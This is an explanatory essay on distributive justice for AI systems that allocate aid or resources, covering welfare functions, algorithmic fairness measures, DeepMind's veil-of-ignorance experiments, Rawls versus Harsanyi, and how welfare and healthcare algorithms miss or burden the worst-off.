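# Should AI systems that allocate resources or assistance prioritize the worst-off?

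## What it means to prioritize the worst-off

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy about how a society should divide benefits and burdens among its members. Legislators, officials, doctors and charities have always made most of these decisions. Software now makes some of them, or helps people make them, by ranking applicants for aid, patients for treatment or pupils for extra tuition. Such a system could favour the people who have least, maximize the total benefit, or follow some other rule.

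A system that allocates by optimizing needs an objective, and any objective ranks some distributions above others, so its builders cannot really avoid deciding how much priority to give the worst-off. The most common objective in machine learning is to minimize a model's average error. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that if error stands for harm to the person concerned, this objective is already utilitarian, because it permits harm to one person whenever others gain enough. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a theoretical study of allocation under privacy limits, maximizes the sum of everyone's welfare. It acknowledges that this objective gives the same score to a world where half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 as to a world where everybody has 0.5.

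Giving the job to a language model without any formula does not avoid the problem. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks, which stood in for work opportunities, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They concluded that most of the 20 favoured total output and caused severe inequality as a result. Their results only half support this. The allocations were unequal. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, every model scored between 0.41 and 0.64, while assigning tasks at random scored 0.82. But the models did not get much output from this inequality. Their best return was 69, against 122 for a simple rule that kept to the strongest performers. Because the recipients were programs, the experiment is weak evidence of how a model would treat people in need.

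### Five rules and four people

Suppose four people start with 2, 4, 8 and 10 units of well-being, and a system can bring about one of four results.

| Option | Outcomes | Total | Smallest | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 14, 20 | 40 | 2 | 7.71 |
| B | 5, 8, 10, 12 | 35 | 5 | 8.48 |
| C | 6, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | 6 | 7.97 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 6.44 |

The utilitarian rule chooses the allocation with the largest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. It therefore chooses A, where the two people who already had the most receive the whole gain.

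Maximin chooses C, the allocation in which the person with least has as much as possible. Compared with B, C gives the first person one more unit and takes two from each of the other three. Maximin cannot rank two allocations with the same minimum. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates a harsh consequence of both rules with a man called Darsh. He and everyone in some group have a serious chronic illness, and he also gets headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else. Both rules favour using it for his headaches, however large the group.

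Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, though benefits to better-off people still count. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made the view prominent, compared it to breathing at altitude. People high on a mountain struggle for breath because of how high they are, and would struggle just as much if nobody stood lower down. Likewise, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of that person's own level, whatever anyone else has. The standard formal version applies a function to each person's well-being and adds up the results. The function always increases with well-being, but more and more slowly. If the function is the logarithm, B comes out best.

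The floor rule guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. With a floor of 5, options B, C and D all qualify, and the rule selects B because it has the largest total. Raising the floor to 6 leaves only C, and at 7 no option qualifies, so the rule needs a further instruction for cases where the minimum can't be met for everyone. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes such a case, in which ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only forty units. If the food is divided equally, each person gets four units and all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. If only survival counts, maximin gives no guidance here, because someone dies under every allocation.

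Under strict equality, the best allocation is the one with the smallest gaps between people, which is D, even though all four people are worse off in D than in C. Reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off is called levelling down. Parfit objects that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must regard levelling down as in one way a change for the better. An egalitarian who also values well-being can still prefer C to D overall, and only has to accept that D is better in one respect. Parfit later wrote in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

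### One number for how much priority

A welfare function turns everyone's individual outcomes into one score, so that a program can rank allocations. The utilitarian rule, the sum of logarithms and maximin all belong to, or border on, a single family:

W = Σ u^(1−a) / (1−a)

Here u is each person's outcome, which must be above zero, and the designer chooses a, which must be zero or larger. At a = 0 the formula is the sum of the outcomes. At a = 1 it would divide by zero, so the sum of the outcomes' logarithms replaces it. As a grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, which ranks allocations by their smallest outcome. The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced functions of this kind in 1970.

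A designer's choice of a determines how much a gain for one person counts relative to the same gain for another. A small gain for someone at level u raises the score in proportion to u^(−a). If one person has half as much as another, a small gain for the first counts the same as an equal gain for the second at a = 0, twice as much at a = 1, and 32 times as much at a = 5. In the four-person example, A scores highest when a is below about 0.47, B from there to about 4.6, and C above that. D never scores highest, because C gives everyone more than D does and the score rises whenever anyone gains.

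A case that Parfit took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows that giving "some priority" to the worse off does not settle which option to choose. A parent must choose between the city, where a sick child can get treatment, and the suburb, where a healthy child would do better. Parfit's figures for the children's well-being are 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick one in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, and it still comes out ahead when we add the logarithms of the figures, even though that method gives priority to the worse off. The city comes out ahead only when the parameter a exceeds about 1.9. A designer who finds the city obviously right is therefore committed to a value of a above that level, which is higher than many would choose at first.

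The formula also commits its user to thinking in ratios, since multiplying everyone's outcome by ten doesn't change the ranking. In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) work with the ratio family and two alternatives: Kolm functions, which keep the same ranking when everyone receives the same extra amount, and Gini functions, which weight people by their rank from the bottom. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) reject the idea that priority should stay the same at every level of prosperity. Taking emergency medicine as their model, they construct welfare functions that become more utilitarian as a society's welfare falls and closer to maximin as it rises. They also construct the reverse, for cases such as school spending, where governments have moved resources towards vulnerable students in a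 crisis. Both versions are mathematically sound, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

Some reasons for choosing a welfare function are technical rather than moral. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* gives partly technical reasons for using the sum of everyone's welfare. If one person's welfare is zero, both the product (which ranks allocations as the sum of logarithms does) and the minimum are zero. Functions that depend so heavily on one individual fit badly with methods meant to hide any individual's data.

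Pardeshi and colleagues face the same problem with zeros when a program has fewer resources than people, because in their model anyone who misses out gets nothing. They therefore score each person's expected benefit, which is the chance of receiving the resource multiplied by its average benefit to that person. With this measure, maximin can have the odd result of giving most of the care to the patient who benefits least from it. For example, if two patients share one health visit a week, and a visit is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, maximizing the sum of expected benefits gives every visit to the second patient. Maximizing the sum of their logarithms splits the visits evenly. Maximin gives the first patient three visits in four, so that each patient has an expected benefit of 0.75. The model does not account for who was sicker or poorer to begin with.

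### From parity to the worst-served group

Algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, started from the idea of equality. Its standard tools are parity measures, which require some statistic to match across groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive a favourable decision. Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same recall, the share of true cases it finds, for each group.

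A designer can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The designers can flag more of the borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. At some point, flagging more would reduce accuracy too much. The designers can still reach parity by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, which means more missed cancers and no benefit to any Black patient. This happens even without bad programming, because a method that must equalize recall while losing as little accuracy as possible will change the cases the model is least sure about, and both groups have such cases.

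Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The toolkits achieved parity partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the advantaged group. This is not levelling down in the strict sense, because the disadvantaged group gained, though some of the advantaged group's loss may have benefited no one. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group, which is closer to strict levelling down.

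*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed an alternative, which is to judge a model by the expected utility of a cautious person who does not know which of the affected people they will be. The paper compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of equality ranks the first model higher, while the paper's measure, which uses the welfare family above with *a* between 0 and 1, ranks the second higher. Maximin also ranks the first higher, because its worst-off person gets 0.02 more.

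In experiments with the method on data about reoffending and crime rates, inequality was lower when the required level of welfare was higher. Greater risk aversion led to a larger loss of accuracy. But in the regression task, the model met the demanding targets mainly by adding a constant to everyone's prediction. If the prediction is a salary or a loan, someone has to pay for the increase. The method provides a way to compare distributions of benefit but doesn't include a budget, so it does not yet show an agency with a fixed number of places how to allocate them.

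Minimax group fairness applies maximin to a model's errors by choosing the model that makes the highest group error as low as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) finds such a model through a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. The learner trains on weighted data, the regulator raises the weight of the groups with the most error, and the learner trains again. If some available model gives every group an error of 20 per cent, the minimax model's worst group has an error of at most 20 per cent, so no group does worse than under the equal-error model. When several models tie on the worst group's error, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimizes the second-worst group's error, as leximin does.

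A rule that compares group averages can still overlook individuals who are badly off. Rigobon describes minimax group fairness as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them (Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, here means maximin). In the four-person example, if the first and fourth people form one group and the second and third form another, the lower group average is 9 in A, 8.5 in B and 7 in C. Maximin over groups therefore selects A, which leaves one person with 2.

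Some proposed repairs set floors. In a second version of their method, Diana and colleagues cap every group's error and then minimize overall error, because loosening the cap slightly can sometimes reduce overall error a lot. Mittelstadt and colleagues want designers to set minimum acceptable rates, such as a lowest permitted recall, instead of equal ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping equality but giving each group a baseline, set at what it would have had without any fairness requirement, so that nobody can pull the better-off group down. With the four people's starting points as baselines, this rules out D. It also rules out every equal allocation below 10 each, and since none of the options can supply 10 each, the designer must again decide how much inequality to accept.

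### Three meanings of "worst-off"

All these rules take for granted that someone has identified the worst-off, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

The worst-off can mean the people with the lowest welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of prioritarianism ranks people by well-being over a whole lifetime, so a prosperous 80-year-old man with pneumonia may be far better off than a healthy 20-year-old woman who has always been poor. Welfare is only one possible measure, however. The encyclopedia's *Egalitarianism* (2025) also lists resources, opportunities and capabilities among the things that egalitarians have wanted to distribute equally, and a person can be worst-off by one measure but not by another.

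In an emergency department, "worst-off" usually means most urgent, so the man with pneumonia goes first. Urgency is also different from the ability to benefit. Echenique and colleagues give the example of a ventilator that multiplies a patient's chance of survival by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.5 and two patients have chances of 0.2 and 0.6, the ventilator adds 0.1 for the sicker patient and 0.3 for the other. Treating the sickest first would therefore save fewer lives on average.

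In most of the machine-learning work, the worst-off are the people the system serves worst. Minimax group fairness protects the group with the highest error, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to protect individuals whose preferences a model predicts poorly. A rich and healthy person may be worst-off in this sense, for example when a speech recognizer fails to understand their unusual accent.

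An AI system can leave disadvantaged people worse off by giving them more of what it allocates. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, discusses a bank that adopts demographic parity so that a disadvantaged group gets loans as often as everyone else. More people in the group then receive loans they cannot repay, and the defaults damage their finances. Buijsman advises first identifying the most vulnerable group and then choosing the fairness measure that affects it most, which in this case means watching for wrongly approved loans.

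## What people choose for an AI assistant behind a veil of ignorance

No formula can determine which of these rules an AI system should follow. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed choosing the rules for a whole society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position you will occupy. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant in roughly this way.

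### Rawls, Harsanyi and the worst position

Rawls imagined people who have to agree on the principles of their society without knowing their class, wealth, talents or even their aims in life. They care about their own interests but have no way to favour themselves. In outline, his case for the worst-off has three steps:

1. A choice of rules is fair if nobody making it knows which position they will hold, because nobody can then bend the rules in their own favour.
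2. People choosing in this way would protect the worst position, since any of them might end up in it.
3. Rules that people would choose under fair conditions are just, so a society should arrange its inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

The conclusion is the difference principle, which Rawls applies to income, wealth and positions of authority. He ranks it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

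The economist John Harsanyi had been using a similar thought experiment since 1953, and he agreed that a choice made in ignorance is impartial. He denied that a rational person would use it to protect the worst position. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes someone who has the same chance, 1/n, of taking each of the n positions in a society. For this person the expected utility of living there is

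(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

which is the average utility of its members. In the four-person example, option A is worth 10 on average and option C 7.5, so Harsanyi's chooser takes A and accepts a one-in-four chance of ending up with 2. Someone who follows maximin takes C, and in Harsanyi's view acts as if they were almost certain to be the unluckiest of the four.

To show how odd that is, he compares a dull, badly paid job in New York with an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New York job is the better choice, however small the risk. In one of his moral examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of an antibiotic. He argues that the difference principle would require giving it to the patient who is also dying of cancer and would gain a few months, even though the other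 patient could recover completely.

Harsanyi's rule can still favor helping the poor. Utility in his theory measures how much something matters to a person, as shown by the risks they would take to get it, and money usually matters more to people who have little. If the figures in the example were incomes, and utility rose with the logarithm of income, his chooser would prefer B to A. But he gives equal gains in utility the same weight, however badly off the people who receive them are.

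Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad guide to most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out three conditions under which he thought it rational. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious option guarantees a minimum good enough that anything above it matters comparatively little, and the other options include results that nobody could accept. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role, so Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances does not by itself refute his argument. People choose a society's basic rules once, for life, and they could lose freedom of religion as well as income. Rawls thought that nobody who took their convictions seriously would risk the right to hold them for a better average outcome.

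Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, added that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He also answered the medical example, calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle" that does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi objected that a country, too, must decide whether its medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and he asked how many people a case must involve before the moral principles change. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls's model expresses an ideal of autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi's an ideal of impersonal concern, and that their dispute was not really about the technicalities of probability.

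Rawls defended caution on the grounds that the alternatives are unacceptable, but this reason no longer applies once an alternative guarantees a decent minimum. He conceded that maximin reasoning alone cannot show that the difference principle is better than a floor rule, and therefore turned to reciprocity. Under a floor rule, better-off people may gain at the expense of the worse-off once everyone has the minimum, and he thought that people at the bottom would come to resent such a society and withdraw from its public life. By 1995, in a passage quoted by the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014), he counted a view with a guaranteed minimum among the reasonable conceptions of justice, though he still preferred his own. So even on Rawls's account, the veil is a better argument against pure maximizing than for maximin.

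### The harvesting experiments

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that tested whether real people protect the worst position. The researchers recruited 2,508 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

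Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a bonus with help from an AI assistant. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and the software assigned each participant to one at random. In four of the five studies, participants believed the other three players were people, but they were bots. Each participant was also the group's anonymous decision-maker and chose one of two rules for the assistant. One was to gather trees "for the players who are most disadvantaged at the start of the round". The other was "Collect as many trees as possible". Under this second rule, the assistant spent its time helping the players who already had the most, because the dense fields yielded more. Participants in the control condition knew their field when they chose, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards.

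| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing the worst-off rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Same design, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game with a moving avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Labels read "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

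An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the worst-off rule. If half of a control group chose it, a ratio of 2.6 would correspond to about 72 per cent behind the veil. Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimate of the effect's size because they were by far the largest and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The ratio of 9.3 comes from a small sample and is very imprecise. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), DeepMind's summary for the public, says that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, which goes beyond what the paper reports for study 5.

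After the round, each participant received a new field from the software and said which rule they would choose with that field. For some people, the rule they had chosen earlier had helped them but would now work against them. In study 2, among those who had chosen the worst-off rule and now had a dense field, 66 per cent of people who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30 per cent of the controls. Among those who had chosen maximizing and now had a sparse field, 29 per cent of the veil group kept maximizing, compared with 33 per cent of the controls.

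Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's expectation that people will stand by what they chose in ignorance, but the support is weaker than it appears from the figures. The controls in this comparison had known their field and picked the rule that favoured it. Many presumably picked it for that reason, and so had the same reason to switch when their field changed. The second choice was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle. The samples were small as well. In study 2 only 96 people from behind the veil faced such a conflict, and in study 3 the researchers had to drop 421 of the 707 participants from this analysis because their harvests had upset the expected ranking. In studies 4 and 5 the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their rule.

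### Fairness, wording and £1.50

The researchers also asked participants why they chose their rule, and two raters recorded whether each answer mentioned fairness, equality or equity. In study 1, these mentions explained 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitude to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political orientation. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness influences the choice more than fear of getting a bad field does.

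Comparing participants' stated reasons with their attitude to risk is lopsided, because they gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the results. Someone who has just sent help to the most disadvantaged players will naturally call that fair, and someone who chose the biggest harvest will mention the number of trees, so the reason partly restates the choice. Attitude to risk was measured in a separate questionnaire that had no such built-in connection with the game. The raters' close agreement shows only that they read the answers in the same way.

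Study 4 also suggests that fairness does not explain the whole effect. Participants knew that the other players were bots, which don't benefit from a fair share of trees, yet the veil still made participants more likely to choose the worst-off rule. They may have done so out of habit, in reaction to the wording, or to protect themselves against being assigned a sparse field.

If fairness was nevertheless the main motive, the experiment would support something different from Rawls's derivation. His choosers consider only their own interests, and the veil alone makes them impartial, whereas people who pick the worst-off rule because it is fair are already applying a moral view. The experiment would show that the rule appeals to people who don't know what they would lose under it, but not that self-interest behind a veil would lead them to choose it.

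The wording of the labels may explain part of the veil's effect, since one label mentions disadvantaged players and the other mentions no people. In study 5, participants saw neutral labels with bar charts of the same outcomes, and the veil had no significant effect on their choice. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they reason morally about it. It is just as possible that the word "disadvantaged" influenced participants who saw it. Study 5 cannot separate the two explanations, and with 196 people it may have missed a real effect. A plain label such as "spend more time in the sparse fields" would have been a better test.

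The stakes were also small. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and the basic version took about eleven minutes. A random draw among four fields gives each player a one-in-four chance of each, which is closer to Harsanyi's veil than to Rawls's, and no outcome was close to unacceptable. By Rawls's own conditions, the situation did not call for maximin, yet most people behind the veil chose the worst-off rule. That counts against Harsanyi's theory as a prediction of what people do, but he was writing about what rational people should do, and generosity cost these players little money.

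All the participants lived in one country and judged one kind of task. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers say they would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and with other uses of AI. They add in their paper that people might choose differently if the assistant were more capable or belonged to one of the players.

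### The missing third option

The most serious limitation is that participants had only two rules to choose from. In the four-person example, this is like offering A and C without B. Only the utilitarian rule then selects A. Maximin, the sum of logarithms and a floor of 5 all select C, and maximin differs from the other two only when B is available. A majority for the worst-off rule over maximizing therefore shows that most people in this setting rejected pure maximizing, but it is very little evidence of how much they would take from everyone else to help the worst-off person.

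People have tended to choose a floor rule when researchers have offered one. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether groups of American students would choose the difference principle under conditions meant to resemble Rawls's, with a veil of ignorance and a unanimous decision. Most groups instead agreed to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Polish students who later took the same test mostly agreed on that rule too, and individually ranked the difference principle lowest. The comparison with a solitary choice about trees is not exact, because these students were choosing rules for income and had to agree with one another. Still, they preferred the kind of rule that Rawls found hardest to argue against. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge these results and recommend testing floor rules for AI, along with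 rules such as equal help for everyone.

Not every experiment finds that people behind the veil lean towards helping the worst-off. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which participants' status changed over five rounds. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favoured the top. Once they knew their places, people at the top were content with this and people at the bottom wanted more equality, and their views kept changing as their status changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that choices made behind a veil are especially stable.

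### When the veil favours the greater good

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite result to the harvesting studies. One of its cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a sixth person into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in six otherwise. These participants were then more willing to approve of pushing in the ordinary version of the dilemma than people who had not done the exercise.

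The exercise also made people more likely to choose the larger benefit in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about autonomous vehicles and a real donation to one of two charities. In one vehicle experiment, the comparison group did a similar exercise but imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger whom the car might sacrifice to save nine pedestrians. People who had imagined an equal chance of being each person were still more likely to favour saving the nine. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from impartiality, not from practice with probabilities or with seeing other points of view. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) give perspective-taking a larger role in their critical review, *Moral Decision Making*.

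The two sets of results are compatible because the options were very different. On the footbridge somebody dies either way, so maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin then compares how the second-worst-off person fares. That person lives if one person dies but not if five do, so leximin favours saving the five. The utilitarian rule and prioritarianism also favour this, at least if the six people were equally well off to begin with. The usual objection to pushing concerns what we may do to the person on the bridge, which none of these rules covers. In the harvesting game, by contrast, the larger total went to players who were already ahead, so maximizing the total and helping the worst-off required different choices. A prioritarian could agree with the veil group in both experiments.

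The design of the options therefore has a good deal of influence on which theory the veil seems to support, so we should be wary of drawing moral conclusions directly from either experiment. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings lend support to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Weidinger and colleagues are more careful, writing that the debate is normative, so their evidence can inform the answer but cannot conclusively settle it.

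This concession matters because the experiments bear mainly on one step of Rawls's argument, the claim about what people would choose. Counting participants' choices does not establish whether ignorance makes a choice fair, or whether a fair choice makes a rule just. Weidinger's participants also knew far more about themselves than Rawls's veil allows, including their incomes, talents and politics. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, mention the objection that no real decision-maker can be in the position Rawls described. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers say that such experiments should not determine the principles for AI on their own, and that choosing those principles requires democratically legitimate processes.

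Rawls also restricted his argument to large-scale institutions, so it does not cover how an assistant shares its help among four players unless AI systems can count as part of a society's institutions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the paper, has argued that some do.

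## Whether welfare agencies and hospitals should build this priority into their algorithms

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. He thought people disagree too deeply for designers to try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. He also warned that technical methods can favour one kind of theory. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, suits utilitarianism better than a rule that everyone should have enough.

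For society's major institutions, Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more definite answer:

1. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure, the major institutions that together shape people's life chances. Technology is part of these institutions, because people and tools together determine how a court or a benefit office works.
2. AI now shapes many of them. It influences who gets bail, welfare, public housing, loans and insurance, and which job adverts people see.
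3. Rawls gives two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice, and these systems meet both. They deeply affect people's life chances, and they influence whether many separate transactions add up to inequality that threatens people's equal standing.
4. Rawls's principles therefore apply to these systems, and the difference principle is one of them.

Under this standard, a system fails if it leaves the most disadvantaged people worse off than before, however efficient it is. Fully applied, the standard also requires the system to make the worst-off as well off as possible "relative to alternative system designs". Suppose new software cuts every claimant's wait for benefits by a day. It meets the first requirement, but not the second if another workable design would have cut the poorest claimants' wait by a week. Gabriel doesn't think governments can leave helping the worst-off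 entirely to taxes and transfers, because money paid later may not repair damage to people's self-respect.

The first three steps do not depend on the difference principle. Someone who prefers a floor rule can accept them and conclude that a benefit office's software must secure a minimum for everyone. The argument shows that software in major institutions should follow the same principles as the institutions. The choice of principle comes from Rawls, whose case against a floor rule was the weakest part of his theory.

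Gabriel argues that the standard applies most clearly to AI in core economic functions, and he calls attempts to extend it more widely "somewhat inconclusive". Search engines, for example, affect people profoundly, but it is less clear that they help limit economic inequality. He also suggests that privacy may now belong among the basic liberties, which take priority over the difference principle. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, concludes that mass surveillance would be wrong even if it benefited the least advantaged. This constrains welfare agencies, which need a lot of data about people to find the poorest.

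### Whole societies and single systems

One objection is that Rawls restricted his theory to the basic structure of society, as the Prindle Institute (2026) also stresses. He held that we cannot judge one person's share apart from the whole system that produced it. The principle would then not apply to a decision about one benefit claim, just as it does not apply to a doctor's choice between two patients.

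The best answer is to treat the algorithm itself as an institution, as Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose in *Transparency as design publicity*. An algorithm's morally important features, such as which groups bear most of its errors, appear only over many decisions. The public should therefore judge its goal, how its designers made that goal measurable, and its performance. If all of these are justifiable and officials use the algorithm consistently, Loi and colleagues consider every resulting decision justified, even those based on wrong predictions. Someone wrongly refused food aid would find that hard to accept, and would reasonably want a right of appeal as well.

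This answer works well for a national eligibility formula, which the law imposes on everyone who needs help, but less well for private organizations. Westerstrand explains that some scholars count only legally coercive institutions as part of the basic structure, while others include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives, and that Rawls's own statements partly conflict. The narrower reading covers a public benefit office but not a private lender.

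In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, Franke (2024) argues that society as a whole may not satisfy the difference principle even if every system does. Suppose Ana and Ben both depend on two offices, one offering housing support and the other training. Ben has more to gain from the housing support and Ana from the training.

| Rule in each office | Housing office | Training office | Combined |
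|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |
| Largest total | Ana 2, Ben 6 | Ana 6, Ben 2 | Ana 8, Ben 8 |

Each office protects whoever would get least from it, and as a result both people end up with less than they could have had.

Somebody with authority over both offices has to choose the two rules together, even if each office looks at people's overall position. Buijsman recommends looking at overall position because, he argues, what matters is the absolute welfare of the people who are worst-off in society as a whole. He admits that agencies often lack the information to estimate this, especially over the long term. Even with full information, an office that wants to raise the lowest overall position will not change its rule first, because if the housing office alone changes its rule, Ana ends up with 5 and Ben with 9.

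Franke's objection is therefore a good reason not to put a maximin formula into every system separately, but a government can still ask how all its systems together affect the people with least. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more for fairness than changing algorithms. That may be right, but a benefit office can do neither and still needs a rule for dividing its budget.

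### How systems miss or burden the people they should help

Gabriel quotes a passage from *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, that describes a "feedback loop of injustice" in public assistance. Marginalized people have to hand over more data when they claim benefits, and agencies then use the data to single them out for suspicion and extra scrutiny. For example, a family that gets counselling through a public programme leaves a government record, while one that pays for the same counselling privately does not. If an algorithm treats such records as signs of risk, the first family will look riskier merely because it was poorer.

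*Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes a similar burden in American healthcare. NarxCare, a system for monitoring prescriptions, was originally meant to help law enforcement detect drug misuse. Its warning signs included seeing several doctors, travelling a long way and paying in cash. Doctors then began to consult it before prescribing pain medication, which shut out some patients who lived far from specialists, needed several of them, or could not afford insurance.

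A system can also miss the people in greatest need when its designers want it to find them. Heinrichs cites the best-known case, from research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. To assign patients to an extra-care programme for people with high health risks, an algorithm used their past healthcare costs to predict how much care they would need. But costs also depend on how much care people have been able to get. Among patients with the same past costs, people of colour were significantly sicker than white patients. When the researchers used health status instead of costs, the number of people of colour who qualified rose significantly.

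The designers could not have solved this problem with a different welfare function. Even maximin would have given absolute priority to whoever ranked as neediest, and the ranking was wrong. An agency's choice of what to measure may matter more to the worst-off than its choice between maximin and a milder form of priority.

### The limits of prediction

Even with the right measure, predictions about individuals are often poor. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, judge a system by the share of the truly worst-off that it finds. An agency wants to find a fraction β of the population and has the staff to screen a fraction α, meaning that it looks at these people's cases more closely. It screens the people with the worst predicted outcomes. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve, the share it finds is

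V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns each fraction into a cut-off point on a standard bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the fraction of people who fall below both cut-offs. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, and its square root, ρ, is the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

The formula gives the following results for an agency that wants to find the worst-off 200 people in a population of 1,000.

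| People screened | R² | Worst-off people found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 (random choice) | 40 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 87 | 44% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 109 | 54% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 138 | 69% |

With an R² of 0.25, the agency misses more than half of the people it is looking for. Screening another 200 people raises the share it finds by about 25 percentage points, while the large improvement in prediction raises it by about 11. The extra screening is therefore better value unless it costs more than about 2.3 times as much as the improvement in prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that small increases in capacity usually achieve more than equally small increases in R². The main exceptions are systems whose predictions are almost worthless or nearly perfect.

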